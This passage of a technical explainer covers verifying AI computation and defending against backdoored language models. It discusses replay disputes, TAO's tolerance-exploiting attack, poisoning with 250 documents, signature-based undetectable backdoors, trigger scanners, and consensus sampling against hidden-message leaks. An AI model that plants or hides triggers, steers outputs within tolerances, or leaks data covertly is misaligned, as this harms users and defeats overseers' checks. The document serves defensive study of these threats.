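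- If only the output differs, the referee fetches the inputs, checks them against their hashes and runs the operator.

Only the last case requires any of the model's arithmetic. Even the largest operator in most language models splits into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory, and Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources it takes to run the model. The same method works for inference. Another system, opML, breaks the disputed unit down further, into low-level commands, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

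### What exact repetition costs

Numerical noise would make two honest trainers with different GPUs disagree, and the referee would reject at least one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that give the same bits on different hardware. When multiplying matrices, where each entry of the product is a long sum, RepOps lets a GPU calculate many entries at once but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

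This slows the GPU down, especially on small matrices, where there is less other work to do in parallel. The table gives the extra time compared with ordinary operators.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

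On an A100, two trainers using RepOps would together use about 3.3 times as much computation on the 1-billion-parameter model as one trainer without RepOps. Cryptographic proofs need no second trainer, but they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

The first version of RepOps ran each job on one GPU and supported only 32-bit arithmetic. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used a later version to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on a cluster, and published the data and checkpoints. Anyone can now repeat any step of that run on a single ordinary machine, including a Mac. To make this possible, RepOps sometimes has to match the behavior of the least capable hardware. For example, Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes all other processors do the same.

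*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that RepOps took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as 16-bit training. That slowdown is much larger than the 67% in the table, probably in part because the table compares RepOps with 32-bit arithmetic, which is already slow.

CertiSum takes much less computation because it avoids rounding instead of fixing the order of additions. It uses a 4-bit format in which every number is one of a few small values, such as 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with its neighbours. If the shared factors are equal, every product of two such numbers is a whole multiple of one small unit, up to 144 times that unit. A 32-bit number can hold whole numbers up to about 16.8 million exactly, so a GPU can add more than 100,000 of these products in any order without rounding. If the factors are unequal, a sum can need more digits than a 32-bit number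 can hold. CertiSum detects sums that might not fit and calculates them exactly by a slower method. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 99.2% of the matrix results fitted.

With larger inputs, exactness made each training step take 12 to 60% longer for models of 8 to 14 billion parameters than in the same 4-bit training without it. A 200-step run gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. That is a short training run, but the comparison would have shown even a single wrong bit.

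If both parties use the same equipment, they may not need special operators. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that unmodified serving software produced identical results for identical inputs when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs were the same. The referee doesn't need the same GPU, because software described in *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, as long as the referee knows which type of GPU did the work. Both parties could then run their servers at full speed, and a laptop could recompute any disputed multiplication. This method would miss a fault that both servers share, because their results would still agree.

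### Settling a dispute without exact equality

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets the two parties use different GPUs and ordinary software. It gives each operator its own two tolerances.

The **theoretical bound** is the largest error that rounding could cause. For a sum of n numbers, it is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 4,097 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the bound is 0.24. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, replacing n − 1 with 4√(n − 1) lowers the bound in this example to 0.015, and this lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

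Yao and colleagues set the **measured limit** by running each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, recording how much each operator's results differed, and allowing a safety margin of three times the largest differences. For language models, the differences they measured were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

A dispute then goes as follows:

1. The server publishes its answer with hashes of the answer, the input and the model.
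2. A challenger repeats the calculation. If the results differ by more than the measured limits, it opens a dispute.
3. The server divides the model's operators into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output exceeds the limits. They divide that slice again, until one operator remains and both agree on its inputs.
4. If the server's result for that operator lies outside the theoretical bound, the server loses. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operator and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits.

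The committee must have an honest majority, so the team again needs 2f + 1 participants for results that fall between the two limits. But each participant has to run only one operator, not the whole model.

For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to the response time. With two slices at a time, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds in the four models tested, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. Dividing the operators of a smaller language model, BERT-large, into 12 slices cut the rounds to about three. All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic. Commercial services usually run at 16 bits or fewer, where rounding errors are larger, so the limits would probably have to be wider.

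The challenger also has to run the model before it knows whether there is anything to dispute. If nobody does, a false answer stands. TAO makes server operators pay a deposit, which they lose if a challenger proves them wrong. If someone checks 5% of answers, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what an operator saves by cheating. This can deter an operator who wants to save money, but an attacker who badly wants one false answer may be willing to pay the penalty.

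### How much an attacker can change within the limits

A model has thousands of operators, and an attacker could change each one's result by slightly less than its limit, making all the changes point in the same direction so that they build up. Honest errors point in random directions and don't seem to build up in this way. Yao and colleagues found that GPUs typically differed by one part in a million to one in 100,000, with no steady growth from the first operator to the last. If 1,000 errors of 0.00001 simply add up, they total 0.01 when they all point in the same direction, but typically only about 0.0003 when their directions are random.

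To test this, Yao and colleagues wrote an attack that adjusts all the intermediate results at once, within the limits, to make the model choose a particular wrong answer (for Qwen3-8B, a wrong next token). The last column of the table shows how much failed attacks reduced the lead of the model's own choice on average, in logits.

| Limit on each operator | Successful attacks | Reduction in lead when the attack failed |
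| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 0% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Measured, three times as wide | 0% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Theoretical, assuming independent errors | 0.6–2.4% | 7.3–8.4 |
| Theoretical, worst case | 6.4–12.6% | 18.9–21.2 |

The measured limits also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. The theoretical bounds alone are too loose for a language model, so TAO needs the committee.

The 0% may not hold when the model's top tokens are close. The attack targeted tokens drawn at random from five groups, sorted by how far they were behind the model's choice. Even in the closest group, the reported figures imply that the model's choice led by about 18 logits on average. Real choices are often much closer. If the model gives one token a probability of 45% and another 25%, the lead is only 0.6 logits, less than the average reduction under the tightest limits in the table. The attack might work less well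 between two similar tokens, but Yao and colleagues don't report a test of close choices. Their results are good evidence that an attacker can't make the model write an arbitrary word, but an attacker might still be able to reverse a close decision, such as whether to approve a loan, or steer a long answer by reversing several.

Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties between tokens by a rule published in advance, such as taking whichever token comes first alphabetically, so that an attacker can't choose between them. The attacker could still try to influence whether a pair counts as a near-tie. Exact repetition prevents this, so it may be worth the extra computation for close and important decisions.

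### Which of two different models is better?

All these methods work only when both copies are meant to do the same calculation. Two separately trained models do different calculations from the start, so there is no step at which they first diverge. A team choosing between them has to compare both models' outputs with the right answers, which can be expensive to find. To check a model's prediction of how two proteins interact, for instance, a laboratory may have to make the proteins and examine them under an electron microscope.

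*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends refereed delegation, which Canetti helped invent, to this problem. The team gets help from two provers that can run both models and find the right answers. At least one prover is honest, but the team doesn't know which. The provers could be rival suppliers, each promoting its own model.

Without provers, the team would need on the order of 10,000 test questions with known answers to measure error rates to within one percentage point. With provers, the team chooses the questions and asks each of the two provers to list the right answers and the models' answers. If the lists match, they are correct, because one of them came from an honest prover. If they differ, the team checks one disputed entry itself and discards the list that got it wrong, so it does one experiment instead of 10,000.

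A margin of one percentage point is too coarse for comparing models that rarely fail. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman therefore also give a method that chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small probability that the team can set in advance. Suppose one model is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.5 times the better model's error rate, so the method has to choose the first. The team still needs to find only one right answer itself.

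The method looks only at inputs on which the models disagree, since the others can't make one better than the other. A random sample of about 1/ε² of these is enough, up to a constant factor, so for ε = 0.1 the team needs a few hundred at most times that constant. The difficulty is to draw a fair sample when disagreements are extremely rare and one prover may be lying:

1. One prover states how many inputs the models disagree on, with separate totals for two halves of all possible inputs.
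2. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the other prover points to it. The first prover divides that half in two, and so on, until one input remains and the team can check it. The provers then swap roles.
3. Suppose the total is 10,000. The team draws a random number up to 10,000, say 4,217, and asks for the disagreement with that number in a fixed order.
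4. It uses the same counting procedure to confirm that exactly 4,216 disagreements come before it.

If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee is weaker. The chosen model's average loss can be up to 3 + ε times that of the better one, so a model with twice the loss could be chosen.

The main obstacle is the amount of work the provers must do. An honest prover has to count disagreements among all possible inputs, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this exponential amount of computation. For example, two models might each answer "no" to everything except one secret input, with one of the models always right. Someone who can only ask the models questions can't tell which one is right without finding one of the secret inputs, which requires searching a large share of all possible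 inputs. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, access to the models' full descriptions doesn't solve the problem in general either.

The provers can work quickly if each model depends on only a few known parts of its input, but language models don't, so a team would also have to accept a fixed margin. If the team lets the chosen model's error rate be up to 1.1 times the better model's plus one percentage point, the provers run both models on about 10,100 inputs and find the right answers to about 101, up to constant factors. That is practical, but the extra percentage point can hide rare failures. Misbehaving on one prompt in a million adds only 0.0001 percentage points to a model's error rate, so the team could easily choose such a model over a sound one.

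## Hidden triggers, and comparison with separately trained models

Suppose the component's hash matches, its server passes replay, and the team then tests the model on m prompts picked at random from its ordinary work and finds every answer sound. If the model misbehaved on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of m sound answers in a row would be (1 − p)^m, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/m. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate on such prompts is below about 3/m, which is 0.1% after 3,000 tests.

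This is useful for accidental faults, although a server that handles a million requests a day could still give up to 1,000 bad answers in that time. It is almost worthless against a backdoor. The 0.1% applies only to prompts chosen the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker can deliberately use the trigger, which causes a fault every time. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, the team's chance of hitting it would be about one in 70 million, even if each of its 3,000 prompts contained a different eight-letter string.

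*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model to decide on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company can still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

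### A few hundred documents are enough

Poisoned training data can plant a trigger in a model before the developer publishes it. The experiment with 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

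The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

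Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. So it isn't established that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a finished commercial model. But a developer can't count on more clean data to dilute the poisoned documents, and if those documents are on the public web, several developers may collect them.

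Copies of the poisoned model are no help, even during an attack, because they give the same malicious answer to the attacker's request.

### Backdoors that nobody can find by testing

A digital signature protects the team's file because nobody without the private key can produce a valid one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can use signatures to protect a backdoor in the same way. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, form a valid signature on the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the output the attacker wants. On all other inputs, it behaves exactly like the original.

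A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for a tester who can query both models as often as they like. A perfect reference and any practical number of test prompts would therefore not be enough to find the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester make new ones. The proof covers only testers who can't see inside the model. The altered file has a different hash, and someone with the weights might notice the added part.

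Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. They prove that, for some simple networks, no efficient method can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with the weights and the training data. An auditor who repeated the training run exactly would use the developer's random numbers and reproduce the backdoor, so the auditor would have to choose the random numbers or generate them jointly with the developer.

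That proof covers networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks and strengthen it, so that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. The attacker can use a secret to change any input into a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the earlier constructions: someone without the secret can produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the attacker's.

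Their own result requires conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The result shows that inspecting the weights can't be a general solution, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the team's model.

Defenders are better off if the backdoor comes from poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the responses they pair with each input. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. Such attackers therefore can't install a rule that is too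 hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the size of the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither set of models did better than guessing.

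The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and a team that has just downloaded a model has none. The team may find some in its logs after an attack. Kaneko also obtained examples with an existing search method when the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. This worked for up to eight strings but usually failed with ten, and it took more examples than the attacker had used.

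### What scanners find

A scanner needs to find only one working trigger, not the whole rule. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well and often reproduce them whole, including the trigger.
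2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs greatly from what it would otherwise write.

According to TechForge (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same reasoning as the 3/m rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

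Part of a trigger is often enough to expose a backdoor. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Attackers may be able to prevent this, since the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly didn't respond to strings that resembled the trigger.

A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, with no fixed wording for a scanner to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used only one sampling setting, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples help much less with such triggers. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*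 reports methods that recovered triggers of this kind from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Some poisoned models need no trigger. An attacker can, for example, make a model mention a particular product whenever someone asks it for a poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They find the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. They sample answers to those tasks and flag the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the base model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked best where the attack had worked best. It also flagged few clean models. It can't find poison that was already in the base model, or in a task outside the 141.

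Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But attackers who design their training around the method can defeat it. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. A scan is worth running, particularly on a fine-tuned model from a public hub, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

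### Comparing answers while the model is in use

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to send the trigger, which gives the team the input it couldn't find by testing. If the team gives the same request to a separately trained model without the backdoor, the two models will answer differently. This works even for the signature backdoor, which is impossible to find in advance, because using it has to change the answer.

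If the models choose from a short list of answers, the team can compare their choices by taking a vote. But two honest models will almost never write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare how likely each model was to write a given answer. Their method accepts an answer readily if several models were about equally likely to write it, and rarely if only one model was likely to.

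Let n now be the number of models taking part, including the component (Kalai and colleagues call this number k), and let s be the number that the team assumes to be safe. A model is safe if it is very unlikely to give a harmful answer to the request in question. The team doesn't need to know which models are safe, or be able to recognise a harmful answer. It also sets a limit of R rounds. Each round goes as follows:

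1. The program picks one of the n models at random and has it write an answer.
2. Every model calculates how likely it would have been to write that answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. The program averages the s smallest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all n. It accepts the answer with that probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it gives no answer, which Kalai and colleagues call abstaining.

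Take three models that decide on loan applications, with n = 3 and s = 2. Models A and B are sound. Model C has a backdoor, and the applicant has used the trigger. The figures are invented:

| Answer | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 69% |
| Refer to a person | 0.298 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.231 | 64% |
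| Approve | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.335 | 0.9% |

A program that used a randomly chosen model's answer would approve the loan 33.5% of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 10 approves it 0.7% of the time and abstains 0.2% of the time.

### Why the risk has a limit

The chance that a round produces a particular answer is the chance that a randomly chosen model writes it times the chance that it is accepted. The first chance is the average of all n models' probabilities for that answer. The second is the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all n, so the product is the average of the s smallest. In the table, a round ends in approval with probability 0.335 × 0.009, or 0.003.

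The average of the s smallest probabilities can't be larger than the average over any s models, including the safest s. Adding this up over all harmful answers shows that one round is no more likely to produce a harmful answer than the safest s models are on average. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average. In the example, the limit is 10 × 0.003, or 3%, and the actual risk is well below it.

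To get past this limit, an attacker must plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models. With three models and s = 2, that means at least two. Counts similar to those for hashes apply here. If up to f models may be compromised, f + 1 models are enough to limit the risk, because the team can set s = 1. But with that setting, a single compromised model can block every answer by giving zero probability to whatever the others write. To guarantee that answers get through, the team needs at least 2f + 1 models, so that the safe ones are in the majority, and the safe models must overlap enough.

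The team has to guess s, just as it had to guess f. If it sets s = 2 and two of its three models have the backdoor, the safest two include a backdoored one, and the limit is useless. This could happen without any break-in if two developers collected the same 250 poisoned documents. Models without the backdoor also share many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

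The limit also applies to hidden messages. A compromised model could conceal a password in the wording of a harmless-looking answer, where no reader could detect it. Kalai and colleagues prove that with consensus sampling, an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 bits for R = 10. Leaks add up over repeated requests, so in the worst case a 128-bit encryption key could leak in about 37 answers.

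### How often there is no answer

The chance of abstaining depends on how much the models overlap. Let Z, the measure of overlap, be the sum over all possible answers of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each answer. In the loan example, Z is 0.300 + 0.149 + 0.003 = 0.452. Each round produces an answer with probability Z, so all R rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)^R. If Z is 0.2 and there are ten rounds, the chance of abstaining is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

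| Overlap Z | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Increasing the number of rounds, R, reduces abstentions, but doubling R also doubles the upper limit on the risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

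Z can be lower than the overlap between the safe models, because a compromised model can give zero probability to all their answers. With three models and s = 2, Z can be as low as half that overlap. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, Z may be only 0.1, and the team can be sure only that the system will abstain at most 35% of the time with ten rounds.

Long answers are a serious problem for this method. Suppose two honest models differ only in a punctuation habit that one follows 60% of the time and the other 40%. They overlap by 0.8 on a single choice, but by only about 0.04 on an answer where the choice comes up 100 times and they make it independently each time. With a hostile third model, the method could then abstain 80% of the time after ten rounds. Real models may overlap more, since a model tends to keep the punctuation style it starts with. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier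 experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

Their own experiments don't test this. One used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

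Both ordinary sources were the same model, however, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave zero probability to everything except its own image, so Z is 0.5 and the predicted abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The results are consistent with these rates, given only 30 prompts. They confirm that the method works as the mathematics predicts, but not that separately trained models overlap enough to make it practical. The other experiment used artificial distributions over 64-bit strings, so it doesn't test that overlap either.

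Consensus sampling is therefore better suited to short, constrained answers, such as whether to approve a payment or which program to run. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having one small, trusted model write the answer from short hints that the large models supply. The small model's outputs would vary less, so the answers it could give from different hints might overlap more.

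The method also takes more computation than running one model. With an overlap of 0.2 and a limit of ten rounds, an average request takes about 4.5 rounds, and in each round one model writes an answer and the others compute its probability. Every model must be able to return the probability of a text that another model wrote, which rules out services that return only text.

### Always giving an answer

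*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected answers that had the highest chance of acceptance, up to s of them. It then adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the models gave each shortlisted answer and returns the answer with the highest total. This is meant to stop hostile models from blocking a good answer by giving it a very low probability.

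The paper derives a limit on the risk with two terms:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of a forced answer)

It calls the second term negligible, which in cryptography means it shrinks extremely fast as a security setting grows. This is true if the overlap Z stays fixed and the number of rounds R keeps rising. But with an overlap of 0.2 and five rounds, (1 − Z)^R is 0.33. If half of the forced answers were harmful, the total risk would be 16% even if the safe models never gave a harmful answer.

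Adding rounds shrinks the factor, but getting it below 0.1% takes 31 rounds at an overlap of 0.2 and 688 at an overlap of 0.01. Each added round also increases the first term. The proof assumes there are no more rounds than models, so 31 rounds would require at least 31 models.

The rule for choosing a forced answer can favour the attacker. In the loan example, n − s is 1, so only the largest probability counts. Model C gives approval a probability of 1, higher than any other answer's, so approval is chosen whenever it reaches the shortlist. With five rounds, this happens in about 35% of the cases where all rounds fail. The total chance of approving the loan is 2.4%, compared with 0.6% for ordinary consensus sampling, which abstains 4.9% of the time instead of forcing an answer.

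In simulations, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a "safe rate" about six times that of consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of requests for which the final answer came from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. The abstention rates in the paper make it possible to work out how often an unsafe model supplied the answer:

| Situation | Consensus sampling: safe model | Unsafe model | No answer | Reliable version: safe model | Unsafe model |
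| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe models in the majority | 20% | 8% | 72% | 83% | 17% |
| Half the models unsafe | 16% | 12% | 73% | 81% | 19% |
| Unsafe models colluding | 1% | 16% | 83% | 68% | 32% |

The reliable version answers many more requests, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But in the first and last rows, it also returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Neither figure measures harm directly, because an unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling tends to accept an unsafe model's answer only when safe models might have written it too. The researchers also simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones.

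A forced answer might be acceptable where any reply is better than none and a bad one does little damage. For loans or payments, abstaining is safer, because a triggered backdoor makes all rounds more likely to fail. If model C behaves like model A when there is no trigger, all five rounds fail about once in three million requests, compared with about once in 20 when the trigger is present. The team should send requests that fail every round to a person and log them, since they may be its first examples of the trigger.
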